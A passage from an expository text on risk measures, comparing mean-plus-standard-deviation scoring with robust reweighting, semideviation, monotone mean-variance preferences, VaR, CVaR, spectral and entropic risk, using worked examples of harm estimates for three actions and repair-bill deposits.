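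Another approach is to use the whole estimated distribution and calculate how high the average loss could be if its probabilities were somewhat wrong. The result is still the mean plus $k$ standard deviations, but $k$ now depends on how far the true probabilities might be from the estimated ones.

Suppose the loss takes the values $L_i$ with estimated probabilities $p_i$, and the true probabilities are $q_i$. The chi-square distance between them is

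$$\sum_i \frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

We want the largest average loss among all probabilities within distance $r$. Changing the probabilities raises the average by $\sum_i (q_i - p_i)(L_i - \mu)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the chi-square distance times the standard deviation of the loss. The worst average is therefore at most

$$\mu + \sqrt{r}\,\sigma.$$

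The probabilities that reach this value are

$$q_i = p_i\left(1 + \sqrt{r}\,\frac{L_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

These probabilities shift weight from low losses to high ones, in proportion to each loss's distance from the mean. They sum to one automatically, but for large $r$ the formula can make the probability of the lowest loss negative. When that happens, the true worst case is lower than $\mu + \sqrt{r}\,\sigma$.

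With $r = 1$, the worst case for the repair bills raises the probability of a 1,000 bill from 2% to about 16% and that of a 100 bill from 8% to about 12%. The average bill is then 169, the same as the deposit calculated in the first section with a multiplier of one. An agency that demands this deposit could explain, without mentioning standard deviations, that it wants the owner to be able to pay the average bill even if the expensive breakdown is nearly eight times as likely as estimated from the records.

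We can apply the same calculation to action A by reweighting the ten models. With $r = 1$, the probability of the model with the 0.11 estimate rises from 10% to 40%, and the other nine share the remaining 60%. The average estimate becomes 0.4 × 0.11 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.05, which is the mean plus one standard deviation. With $r = 9$, the model with the 0.11 estimate has all the weight, so the average is 0.11. For larger $r$, the formula gives values above 0.11, which no reweighting of these ten models can produce.

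The formula stops being exact at a much smaller multiplier if the outlying estimate is optimistic. Suppose nine models give 0.11 and one gives 0.01. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is still 0.03, so adding one standard deviation gives 0.13, but the true worst case is the highest estimate, 0.11. Here the formula is exact only for multipliers up to one third.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that if the losses span a range of width $M$, the formula overstates the worst case by at most $Mr$. They also prove that, for a bounded loss that isn't constant, the formula is very likely to be exact once the sample is large enough.

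They focus on training models, where the worst-case version has a computational advantage. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average training loss can create several local minima, so an algorithm may settle on a poor one. The worst-case average avoids this problem if the original loss is convex (bowl-shaped). In their classification experiments, training on the worst-case average improved performance on rare classes and slightly worsened it on common ones.

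Duchi and Namkoong let the distance shrink as the sample grows. With $n$ observations, their choice corresponds to $r = 2\rho/n$ for a constant $\rho$, a different quantity from the radius above. The worst-case average is then

$$\mu + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the sample. Since $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is the standard deviation of the average, this is the kind of confidence bound that learning algorithms use. For 100 observations, an approximate 95% upper bound on the average loss adds 1.64 standard deviations of the average, or 0.164 standard deviations of a single loss. That corresponds to $r = 0.027$. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) proves that worst-case calculations of this type give confidence intervals whose coverage becomes exact as the sample grows.

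A distance chosen this way accounts only for sampling error. If future breakdowns may differ from past ones because the machine is ageing, more records won't remove the problem, and a distance that shrinks with $n$ will eventually be too small. The owner can't tell from the data alone how much conditions might change, and so has to make a judgment.

### Other distances, other penalties

The exact formula belongs to the chi-square distance. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which measures the difference between distributions by the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For a small divergence $\eta$, the worst average is

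$$\mu + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma + \frac{\eta}{3}\,\frac{\kappa_3}{\sigma^2} + \cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed distance from the mean. This term is positive when the loss has a long upper tail. The standard deviation is therefore only the first correction, and it is enough by itself only when $\eta$ is small.

Action A has a long upper tail. With $\eta = 0.5$, the first correction is exactly one standard deviation and raises the estimate to 0.05. The full worst case raises the dissenting model's probability to almost 50% and the average to about 0.06. So two people who both use "mean plus one standard deviation" as shorthand for robustness may disagree about how much caution they need.

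Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler both belong to the family of smooth φ-divergences. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) attributes the standard-deviation penalty to the choice of this family and finds no reason to consider only that family. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) derives penalties for several alternatives, including total variation, which depends only on how much probability moves. The worst way to move a small amount of probability is from the lowest loss to the highest, so the penalty is proportional to the range of the losses and does not depend on their standard deviation. For A, moving a tenth of the probability from a loss of 0.01 to a loss of 0.11 adds 0.01 to the expected loss.

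### What a multiplier commits its user to

The choice of $k$ implies a different commitment under each derivation.

| $k$ | Chance of exceeding the limit if the loss is normal | Highest chance for any distribution | Chi-square distance $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 20% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10% | 9 |

Claiming about 98% confidence with $k = 2$ assumes a normal distribution. Without that assumption, one can claim only 80% confidence, or say that the limit covers the average of the worst 20% of cases. Guaranteeing 99% confidence whatever the distribution requires a multiplier of almost 10, which may make every risky option look unacceptable.

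The distribution-free reading also makes sense only when nothing is known beyond the mean and standard deviation. A system that has all ten estimates for action A can calculate its CVaR directly. Over the worst 20% of the estimates, the CVaR is 0.06, the average of the dissenting model's 0.11 and another model's 0.01. The formula with $k = 2$ gives 0.08, and the extra 0.02 protects against distributions that the ten estimates have already ruled out.

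When the estimates are available, the chi-square reading is more informative because it translates $k$ into changed probabilities. All ten models give 0.03 for action B, so reweighting them doesn't change B's score. Action A's score is $0.02 + 0.03k$, which exceeds B's when $k$ is above one third. At $k = 1/3$, the worst-case weighting gives the dissenting model a probability of 20%. Using a larger multiplier, and so choosing B, means treating that model as more than 20% likely, even though its posterior probability is 10%.

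## When does mean plus standard deviation rank options wrongly?

With a multiplier above one third, the mean-standard-deviation measure ranks action B ahead of action A, which can be reasonable caution. But with the same multipliers, it also ranks B ahead of some actions whose loss is no larger than B's under any model, which caution can't justify. A rule avoids this mistake if it satisfies monotonicity, which means that an option whose loss is never larger than another's never has a larger measured risk. For every positive multiplier, the mean-standard-deviation measure violates monotonicity on some distributions, but not all.

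### An action that is never worse

Under action C, nine of the ten models give a probability of harm of 0.03, the same as for B, and the tenth gives 0. C is therefore never worse than B, and it is better if the tenth model is right. C has a mean of 0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.009, so it scores $0.027 + 0.009k$, while B scores 0.03 for any $k$. The score therefore ranks B as safer whenever $k$ is above one third. With $k = 1$, for example, C scores 0.036.

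If the tenth model's estimate for B is lowered by $d$, the mean falls by $0.1d$, but the standard deviation rises from zero to $0.3d$. The score changes by $(0.3k - 0.1)d$, so it rises when $k$ is above one third. This happens because the standard deviation squares each distance from the mean, so an estimate below the mean adds as much to it as one equally far above.

The chi-square derivation, which multiplies each model's probability by $1 + k(L_i - \mu)/\sigma$, gives the same threshold. C's tenth estimate is three standard deviations below the mean, so its new weight is $0.1(1 - 3k)$, which is negative when $k$ exceeds one third. With $k = 1$, the tenth model has a weight of −0.2 and the other nine have a total weight of 1.2, so the weighted average is 1.2 × 0.03 = 0.036. Actual probabilities cannot be negative, so they cannot produce an average above 0.03, the highest of the ten estimates.

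An option's weights are all nonnegative if none of its possible losses lies more than $\sigma/k$ below its mean loss. Such an option can't score worse than another option whose loss is never lower. Its score is the average of its losses under those weights, the other option's average under the same weights is at least as high, and the other option's score is at least as high as that average. Action A meets this condition for multipliers $k$ up to 3, while C meets it only up to one third. The danger of a wrong ranking is greatest when most models agree and a few give much lower loss estimates.

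Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, apply several risk measures to a posterior over models. They also use the mean plus a multiple of the variance, but don't call it a risk measure because, like the mean plus standard deviation, it isn't monotone.

### Scores above 1

Suppose an action's estimated probability of harm is 0 under five models and 1 under the other five. The mean and standard deviation of the estimates are both 0.5, so with $k = 2$ the score is 1.5, which isn't a possible probability. An action that is certain to cause harm under all ten models scores only 1, so it ranks as safer than the first action.

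Using the standard deviation of the harm event leads to the same problem. If harm has probability $p$, the score is $p + k\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which exceeds 1, the score for certain harm, whenever $p$ lies between $1/(1+k^2)$ and 1. With $k = 2$, a 25% chance of harm scores about 1.12 and so ranks as worse than certain harm.

Capping the score at 1 makes it a valid probability and prevents any option from ranking as worse than certain harm. But options that were wrongly ranked as worse now tie with certain harm. With $k = 2$, a 25% chance of harm and certain harm both score 1. The cap also doesn't change the ranking of B and C, whose scores are far below 1.

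A lower cap, set at each action's highest estimate, would reduce C's score to 0.03, the same as B's, but it wouldn't restore monotonicity. Suppose one of the nine models that give B and C the same estimate changes it to 0.06 for both actions. With $k = 1$, B then scores 0.042 and C scores 0.043. Both scores are below the cap of 0.06, so C still ranks worse than B.

### Borch's paradox

Borch's criticism of ranking investments by mean and standard deviation rests on the same problem. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate it with two lottery tickets. Each has an even chance of paying −5, but otherwise the first pays 25 and the second pays 45. Nobody would prefer the first. Payoffs are counted as gains here, so the cautious score is Baumol's floor, $E - K\sigma$.

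| | 25 or −5 | 45 or −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 25 |
| Floor with $K = 0.5$ | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Floor with $K = 1$ | −5 | −5 |
| Floor with $K = 2$ | −20 | −30 |

When $K$ exceeds 1, the ticket with the smaller prize has the higher floor. Both floors are then below −5, although neither ticket can lose more than 5. Baumol's rule also uses the mean, so it wouldn't discard the better ticket.

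Borch argued more generally that if an investor is indifferent between two different combinations of mean and standard deviation, there are two lotteries with those means and standard deviations, the same chance of winning and the same payoff for losing. He gave formulas for them. The lotteries differ only in the prize, so any sensible investor would prefer the one with the larger prize. Borch concluded that indifference curves, which join equally attractive combinations, can't exist, and warned his students that mean-variance analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

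Borch's formulas, applied to Baumol's floor, give lotteries with a winning chance of $K^2/(1+K^2)$, which is 80% when $K = 2$. If a lottery pays a prize with an 80% chance and nothing otherwise, its floor is 0 whether the prize is 12.5 or 25. If the chance of winning is any lower, a larger prize lowers the floor, and a free ticket scores worse than no ticket. Reducing $K$ to 0.5 only moves the problem to chances below 20%.

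Johnstone and Lindley think Borch claimed too much. His lotteries show that an investor can't be indifferent between *all* pairs of options with two given combinations of mean and standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation may still be enough for some restricted classes of options.

They also give their own argument, based on the axiom that if two options are equally attractive, tossing a coin to choose between them should be equally attractive too. With $K = 1$, a certain payoff of 0 ties with an option whose mean and standard deviation are both 10, since both have a floor of 0. A coin toss between the two has a mean of 5 but a standard deviation of about 8.7, because the difference between their means adds to the variance. Its floor is therefore about −3.7. This objection is less serious than Borch's, since CVaR and many other risk measures also violate the axiom and people disagree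 about whether rationality requires it.

### Quadratic utility and distributions of one shape

David Baron published the best-known reply to Borch in 1977. He started from the result that choosing by mean and variance alone, with no restriction on the options, implies a quadratic utility function, $u(x) = 2ax - x^2$. The expected utility is then $2a\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2$. Utility peaks at $x = a$, and beyond that point more money makes the investor worse off.

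An investor with this utility function is indifferent between the two tickets only if prizes of 25 and 45 are equally good, which puts the peak midway between them, at 35. The investor would therefore rather win 35 than 45. Baron points out that Borch's examples always need a payoff beyond the peak, so the paradox disappears if we exclude such payoffs from the start. The means of both tickets already lie below the peak, but Johnstone and Lindley add that every possible payoff must lie below it too. This condition rules out the large gains that an investor may care about most.

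Baron's argument defends mean-variance rules based on quadratic utility, and Baumol's floor is not such a rule. On a graph of mean against standard deviation, the indifference curves are arcs of circles under quadratic utility but straight lines under Baumol's floor.

Another defense of mean-variance analysis restricts the distributions instead of the utility function. If the options' distributions differ only in location and scale, the mean and standard deviation determine each distribution, so investors with any utility function can base their choices on those two numbers. Baron and John Chipman made this argument for normal distributions.

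The floor can rank options wrongly even when their distributions have the same shape. The two lottery tickets are both fair coin tosses with different stakes, yet the floor favours the wrong one when $K$ is above 1. The multiplier must also be no larger than the number of standard deviations between the mean and the worst outcome. This number is 1 for a fair coin toss and infinite for a normal distribution, so every multiplier is safe for normal distributions. The same condition applies to B and C, because B can be treated as C's distribution with its scale reduced to zero. C's worst estimate is one third of a standard deviation above its mean, which again gives the threshold of one third.

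Random mixtures are also a problem for the defence based on normal distributions, because a coin toss between two normal options usually isn't normal. Chipman and Baron replied that mixtures can be ignored because risk-averse investors would rather hold some of each asset than toss a coin between them. Johnstone and Lindley point out that an ordinary share may already be a mixture, since its prospects can depend on, for example, the outcome of a lawsuit. The reply is weaker still for actions A, B and C, because doubt about the model makes the distribution of outcomes a mixture over models, and a system can't take half of one action and half of another.

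Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat proposed a more direct solution in 1969. The investor screens out dominated options before comparing means and standard deviations. An option is dominated if another is at least as likely to reach any given payoff and more likely to reach some. This removes the ticket with the smaller prize. For harm estimates it removes B, so C is chosen. But the screen removes an option only if the dominance is exact. If nine models gave C a probability of 0.0301 instead of 0.03, the screen would remove neither action, and with $k = 1$ B would again score better by a wide margin. The screen also doesn't help a system that compares each action with a fixed limit. With $k = 1$ and a limit of 0.033, the system would allow B and forbid C.

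### How close are mean-variance choices to the best ones?

Levy and Harry Markowitz took a more practical approach, asking how much investors lose by knowing only the mean and variance of each option. *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984) reports that, for various utility functions and historical returns, they found such investors could typically do very well. The 1984 paper extends the question from a finite list of options to all the portfolios an investor could form. Aivazian, Callen and Krinsky, in *Mean-Variance Utility Functions and the Demand for Risky Assets*, credit Levy and Markowitz's work with reviving mean-variance analysis after Borch and other critics had left its standing in doubt.

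An example shows why the approximation can be so good. Suppose an investor's utility is the logarithm of wealth, and a fund returns +20% or −10% at even odds. The mean $E$ is 5% and the standard deviation is 15%. A standard approximation to expected utility is

$$\ln(1+E) - \frac{\sigma^2}{2(1+E)^2},$$

which gives 0.0386. The exact value is 0.0385. But if the two returns are +100% and −90%, the mean is still 5%, the approximation gives −0.36 and the exact value is −0.80. The method works when the possible returns stay fairly close to the mean.

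Studies of real securities have mostly supported the mean-variance approximation to expected utility. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* uses historical returns to compare portfolios that maximise expected log utility with portfolios from suitable mean-variance formulas. The approximations were very good in every case, and the portfolios were virtually identical in many. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, derives a portfolio proportional to Markowitz's without assuming quadratic utility or a particular family of distributions. Accounting for skewness barely changes the mix of assets in his tests. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, argues that critics have confused sufficient conditions with necessary ones. Either quadratic utility or normal returns would justify mean-variance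 analysis, but it can work well without them.

This is good evidence for mean-variance portfolios, but it doesn't support adding two or three standard deviations to an estimate of harm. The log investor above values the first fund as much as a guaranteed return of 3.9%, which is only 0.07 standard deviations below the fund's mean. With a multiplier that small, the rule ranks both C and the lottery tickets correctly. The approximation is also least accurate for distributions with a few extreme outcomes, which are the ones that matter for rare harms.

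### Penalising only bad surprises

One repair is to replace the standard deviation with a measure that ignores favourable surprises. The upper semideviation counts only losses above the mean:

$$\sigma_+ = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(L-\mu,\,0)^2\right]}.$$

Adding $k$ times the upper semideviation $\sigma_+$ to the mean gives a monotone measure as long as $k$ is at most 1. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) states a theorem for deviation measures that satisfy some standard conditions, such as doubling when the loss doubles. Adding such a measure to the mean gives a monotone result exactly when the measure never exceeds the distance from the mean to the largest possible loss. The upper semideviation meets this condition because it is a kind of average of excesses over the mean, and no excess is greater than that distance. Multiplying it by more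 than 1 can violate the condition.

The standard deviation fails the test whatever the multiplier, because a rare and very low loss can make it arbitrarily large compared with the distance from the mean to the largest loss. For C, the standard deviation is 0.009, but the highest estimate is only 0.003 above the mean. Han and colleagues exclude the standard deviation from their class of monotonic measures for the same reason.

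Nine of C's ten estimates exceed the mean by 0.003 and the tenth is below it, so the average squared excess is 0.9 × 0.003² = 0.0000081. C's upper semideviation is the square root of this, about 0.0028. With $k = 1$, C scores 0.0298 and B scores 0.03, so C correctly ranks as the safer action.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper semideviation | Mean plus standard deviation | Mean plus semideviation |
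|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.0285 | 0.050 | 0.0485 |
| Action B | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.0300 |
| Action C | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.0028 | 0.036 | 0.0298 |
| Five models at 0, five at 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.3536 | 1.000 | 0.8536 |

The semideviation hardly changes the score of action A, whose outlying estimate is a bad surprise, so B still looks safer than A. It also keeps the score of the disputed action in the last row below 1. The limit on the multiplier matters because C would score worse than B again if $k$ exceeded about 1.05. Giving A's outlying estimate more influence than $k = 1$ allows would require a different measure.

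### Monotone mean-variance preferences

Another fix keeps the variance penalty but applies it only where it preserves monotonicity. In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004) begin by comparing two investments, each with four equally likely outcomes. The first pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second pays the same except that the 4 becomes a 5. An investor who scores them by the mean minus the variance gives the first 1.25 and the second about 0.56, and so prefers the first even though the second never pays less.

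The general mean–variance score for gains is the mean minus $\theta/2$ times the variance, where $\theta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It is monotone among investments whose payoffs never exceed their mean by more than $1/\theta$. For other investments, the repaired score cuts the highest payoffs down to the ceiling at which this condition just holds, then applies the usual formula. In the example, $\theta$ is 2 and the ceiling is 2.5, so the payoffs of both investments become 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5, and both score 1.625. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean--variance preferences* (2025) describes the same repair as setting aside part of the payoff to make the score of the remainder as high as possible.

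The repaired score is also a worst-case expected value over changed probabilities, with a penalty proportional to their chi-square distance from the original ones. The ordinary mean-variance formula has the same form but allows negative weights. Maccheroni and colleagues exclude negative weights and prove that no other monotone extension changes the original score less.

For harm estimates, the signs are reversed, so the repair raises the lowest estimates. The penalty weight $\theta$ has to be large to have any effect, because squared probabilities are tiny. With $\theta = 100$, the ordinary formula gives C a score of 0.0311, worse than B's 0.03. The repair raises C's tenth estimate from 0 to about 0.019, which lowers C's score to 0.0294 and correctly ranks C ahead of B.

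The choice of formula can greatly change a portfolio. Maccheroni and colleagues give an example in which an investor with $\theta = 10$ divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one that pays between 0.97 and 1.05 per unit invested. They then raise only the best payoff, which has a probability of 10%.

| Best payoff of the risky asset | Multiple of wealth in it, ordinary mean-variance | Multiple of wealth in it, monotone version |
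|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 1.10 | 1.36 | 1.84 |
| 1.20 | 0.67 | 1.84 |
| 2.00 | 0.12 | 1.84 |
| 3.00 | 0.06 | 1.84 |

As the asset's best payoff improves, the ordinary investor cuts the holding almost to zero, while the monotone investor reduces it once and then ignores further improvements.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) object to this indifference in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*. The monotone version gives both investments in the four-outcome example the same score, so the investor has no reason to avoid the worse one. Similarly, if the tenth model's estimate for C were 0.01 instead of 0, the repair would still raise it to 0.019, so C's score wouldn't change even though the action had become more dangerous.

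The proposed solution is to require every outcome to keep at least a minimum share of its original probability when the probabilities are reweighted. If each model must keep at least half of its weight, C scores 0.0284 when its tenth estimate is 0 and 0.0289 when that estimate is 0.01, so the safer action now has the better score. Someone has to choose the minimum, and a higher minimum allows less caution because it limits how far the calculation can reduce the weight of the most favourable models.

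## How do other risk measures compare?

The semideviation and the monotone mean-variance score both keep the mean and change the penalty. Another approach is to decide first which properties any risk measure should have, and then look for measures that have them. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four such properties, now usually called axioms, and used the term coherent for measures that have all four. Mean plus standard deviation lacks only monotonicity. Value at risk, which banks used for many years, lacks subadditivity.

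### The four axioms

We can think of $\rho(L)$, the measured risk of a loss $L$, as the deposit that Majumdar and Pavone's agency requires. Monotonicity means that $\rho(L_1) \le \rho(L_2)$ whenever $L_1$ is never larger than $L_2$, so the agency can't require a larger deposit for a safer machine.

Translation invariance means that $\rho(L + c) = \rho(L) + c$ for any fixed amount $c$, such as the owner's fee of 500. This axiom lets us read $\rho(L)$ as an amount of money, because an owner who has set aside that amount faces a remaining risk of $\rho(L - \rho(L)) = 0$.

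Positive homogeneity means that $\rho(\lambda L) = \lambda\rho(L)$ for any positive $\lambda$. Counting in cents instead of euros multiplies every loss by 100, and should multiply the deposit by 100 too. The axiom also implies that doubling a loss doubles its risk, which is more contentious.

Subadditivity means that $\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2)$. Two machines rarely have their worst years together, so the deposit for the pair shouldn't exceed the sum of the separate deposits. Without this axiom, an owner could sometimes cut the total deposit by moving each machine into its own company, even though the machines would break down as before.

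Under VaR, a company can lower its required deposit by splitting in two. Suppose it owns two machines, each with an independent 4% chance per year of needing a repair that costs 100. The 95% VaR of each machine is 0, because it needs no repair in 96% of years. The chance that at least one machine needs the repair is 7.8%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is 100. The company would have to deposit 100, while two companies with one machine each would deposit nothing. The 95% CVaR is 80 for each machine and about 103 for the pair, so under CVaR splitting would raise the total deposit from about 103 to 160.

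### Disputes over subadditivity and homogeneity

Most academics and regulators now accept subadditivity, but critics object that it can reward mergers too much. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of two insurers 1,000. Each insurer also has a 4% chance of a separate loss of 100, and these smaller losses never coincide with each other or with the catastrophe. If each insurer holds capital equal to its CVaR at 95%, which is 280, they hold 560 together. If they merge, the CVaR falls to 480. The catastrophe then leaves 1,520 of claims unpaid instead of 1,440, and the policyholders bear the extra 80.

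Setting CVaR's confidence level at 99% solves the problem in this example. Each insurer then has to hold 1,000 and the merged company 2,000, so the merger doesn't reduce the total. This works because the probability of the catastrophe is known. A regulator who doesn't know that probability can't be sure the level is high enough.

Mergers also change who goes bankrupt. If two companies are separate, either can fail without bankrupting the other, but if they merge, a large enough loss in one half ruins both. Subadditivity doesn't account for this because it compares only total losses with total deposits.

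The objection to homogeneity concerns size. An investor with 1% of a company's shares can sell them without affecting the price, but one with half of the shares can't, so a position fifty times as large may be more than fifty times as risky. One response is to put the cost of selling into the loss itself. The loss on the larger position is then more than fifty times the loss on the smaller one, and the axiom still holds. Another response is to replace both disputed axioms with a weaker requirement, convexity. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

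$$\rho(\lambda L_1 + (1-\lambda)L_2) \le \lambda\rho(L_1) + (1-\lambda)\rho(L_2).$$

A convex risk measure still rewards spreading a fixed amount of money over several risks, but the measured risk can grow faster than the size of the position. Every coherent measure is convex, but some convex measures, such as entropic risk (defined below), are not coherent.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

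In symbols, the VaR at confidence level $\alpha$ is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{x : P(L \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Action A's 90% VaR would stay at 0.01 even if the dissenting model were certain of harm, because VaR shows where the tail begins but does not measure how bad the tail is.

With a tail share $e = 1 - \alpha$, CVaR is the average of the VaRs at every level above $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{e}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

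For action A this is again 0.11 at 90% and 0.06 at 80%. Some texts define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ greatly when many cases share the same loss. All ten of A's estimates are at or above its 90% VaR of 0.01, so the simpler definition gives their plain mean, 0.02, and adds no caution. The integral avoids this by averaging over exactly the worst tenth.

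Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that calculates VaR and minimises CVaR at the same time. It uses the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_c\left\{c + \frac{1}{e}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(L - c,\,0)\right]\right\}.$$

We can read $c$ as a reserve that someone pays for in advance, with every unit of loss beyond it costing $1/e$. Raising the reserve by one small unit costs one unit and saves $1/e$ units whenever the loss exceeds $c$, so it is worthwhile as long as the probability of exceeding $c$ is above $e$. The best reserve is therefore the VaR, and the expected total cost there is the CVaR.

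For action A at 80%, the total is the reserve plus 5 times the average excess. A reserve of 0 gives 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. A reserve of 0.01 leaves an excess of 0.10 in one model out of ten, so the total is 0.01 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.06. A reserve of 0.05 gives 0.08. The minimum total is 0.06, and the reserve that gives it, 0.01, is also the VaR.

The formula is most useful for choosing among many decisions, such as the weights of a portfolio. Different portfolios have different scenarios in their tails, so calculating each tail first would be slow. With the formula, a computer can search over the portfolio and $c$ together. If the loss is convex in the decision, the whole expression is convex too, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Minimizing VaR doesn't come with this guarantee. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that a portfolio with a low CVaR also has a low VaR, because CVaR is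 never below VaR.

### An adversary who changes the probabilities

CVaR has a second formula, called its dual. Imagine an adversary who may change the probabilities of the scenarios in order to make the average loss as high as possible. The adversary can multiply any scenario's probability by at most $1/e$, and the new probabilities must still sum to one:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_q \sum_i q_i L_i, \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{e}, \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

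The best strategy is to give the maximum probability to the worst scenarios, then to the next worst, until no probability is left. This multiplies the probabilities in the tail by $1/e$ and sets all others to zero, so the result is the average of the tail.

At 90% the limit is a factor of ten, so the adversary can raise the dissenting model's probability from 10% to 100%, and the average estimate becomes 0.11. At 80% the limit is a factor of five, so the adversary can raise that probability only to 50%, and the average becomes 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.06.

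In this formula, the confidence level determines how large an error in the probabilities the user guards against. A 95% CVaR guards against any scenario being up to twenty times as likely as estimated. For the repair bills, the probability of a 1,000 bill rises from 2% to 40% and the probability of a 100 bill is the remaining 60%, which gives the CVaR of 460.

Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure is the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions. The measures differ only in which distributions they allow. Monotonicity follows because probabilities can't be negative, and translation invariance follows because they sum to one. The mean-standard-deviation measure is also a maximum over a set of weights, but some of those weights can be negative, so it can violate monotonicity.

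For action A, any such average equals $0.01 + 0.10w$, where $w$ is the probability the adversary assigns to the dissenting model. All ten models give 0.03 for action B, so every coherent measure does too. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether the measure allows $w$ to exceed 20%.

### Spectral measures

CVaR depends only on the tail. If the nine agreeing models gave 0.10 for action A instead of 0.01, the action would be far more dangerous, but its CVaR at 90% would still be 0.11.

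Spectral measures, the weighted averages of quantiles that Li started from, can avoid this by giving every quantile some weight. One example is half the mean plus half the 90% CVaR, which is 0.065 for action A and about 0.106 for the more dangerous version. VaR isn't spectral, because a spectral measure can't give larger losses less weight than smaller ones, and VaR puts all its weight on one quantile and none on those above it.

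The expected value of the worse of two independent draws is another spectral measure. The chance that at least one draw is the dissenting model is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so the measure for action A is 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.19 = 0.029. This is just below B's 0.03, so A is still the better choice. With the worst of three draws, A's value rises to 0.037 and B becomes better.

To use a spectral risk measure, a decision-maker has to choose a whole curve of weights, while CVaR needs only a confidence level. Few could justify the exact shape of their curve, which may be why CVaR is more common in practice.

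### Entropic risk

Entropic risk gives large losses more influence through an exponential function:

$$\rho_\theta(L) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta L}\right].$$

The positive parameter $\theta$ sets the degree of caution. The measure approaches the mean as $\theta$ approaches zero and the worst case as $\theta$ grows. For small $\theta$, it is roughly the mean plus $\theta/2$ times the variance. Unlike that approximation, it is always monotone, because the exponential function is increasing.

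With $\theta = 20$, the exponentials for action A are $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ for the nine agreeing models and $e^{2.2} \approx 9.03$ for the tenth. Their average is about 2.00, so A's entropic risk is $\ln(2.00)/20 \approx 0.035$. The variance approximation gives only 0.029 because it does not account for the long upper tail. A's entropic risk exceeds B's 0.03 when $\theta$ is above about 15.

The dual formula again has an adversary, who now faces a charge instead of a fixed limit:

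$$\rho_\theta(L) = \max_q\left\{\sum_i q_i L_i - \frac{1}{\theta}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right\}.$$

The second sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Lam's calculation. The adversary can choose any probabilities, but the penalty grows the further they are from the original ones. The adversary's best choice is to multiply each $p_i$ by $e^{\theta L_i}$ and rescale. For action A, this raises the dissenting model's probability to about 45% and the average estimate to 0.055. The relative entropy is about 0.41, so the penalty is 0.41/20, or about 0.020, and subtracting it from the average leaves 0.035.

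Entropic risk isn't positively homogeneous. Doubling the harm from action A in every case would more than triple its entropic risk, from 0.035 to about 0.11. This also violates subadditivity, since the doubled loss is the sum of two identical losses. People whose concern grows faster than the size of a disaster may see this as an advantage. But it also means $\theta$ depends on the units. Someone who wrote A's estimates in percent, as 1 and 11, but kept $\theta = 20$ would get 10.9%, close to the worst case. The correct conversion divides $\theta$ by 100, which is easy to forget.

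Entropic risk is also infinite at every value of $\theta$ for some common heavy-tailed loss distributions, such as the lognormal. Estimates from data are always finite, so the data alone can't show that the true risk is infinite.

### The worst case

The worst case is the largest possible loss, which is 0.11 for action A. It is coherent, and its adversary can put all the probability on any possible scenario. A model with a posterior probability of one in a million therefore counts as much as one with a probability of one half.

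The worst-case measure depends heavily on which scenarios someone thought to include. Adding a model to an ensemble can raise the worst case but never lower it, so a larger ensemble can make the same action look more dangerous. If losses have no upper limit, the worst case is infinite, and the measure can't rank actions with such losses against each other.

The table gives the value of each measure for action A and shows which axioms it satisfies. Action B scores 0.03 on every row.

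| Measure | Action A | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.020 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.050 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR at 90% | 0.010 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR at 80% | 0.060 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR at 90% | 0.110 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
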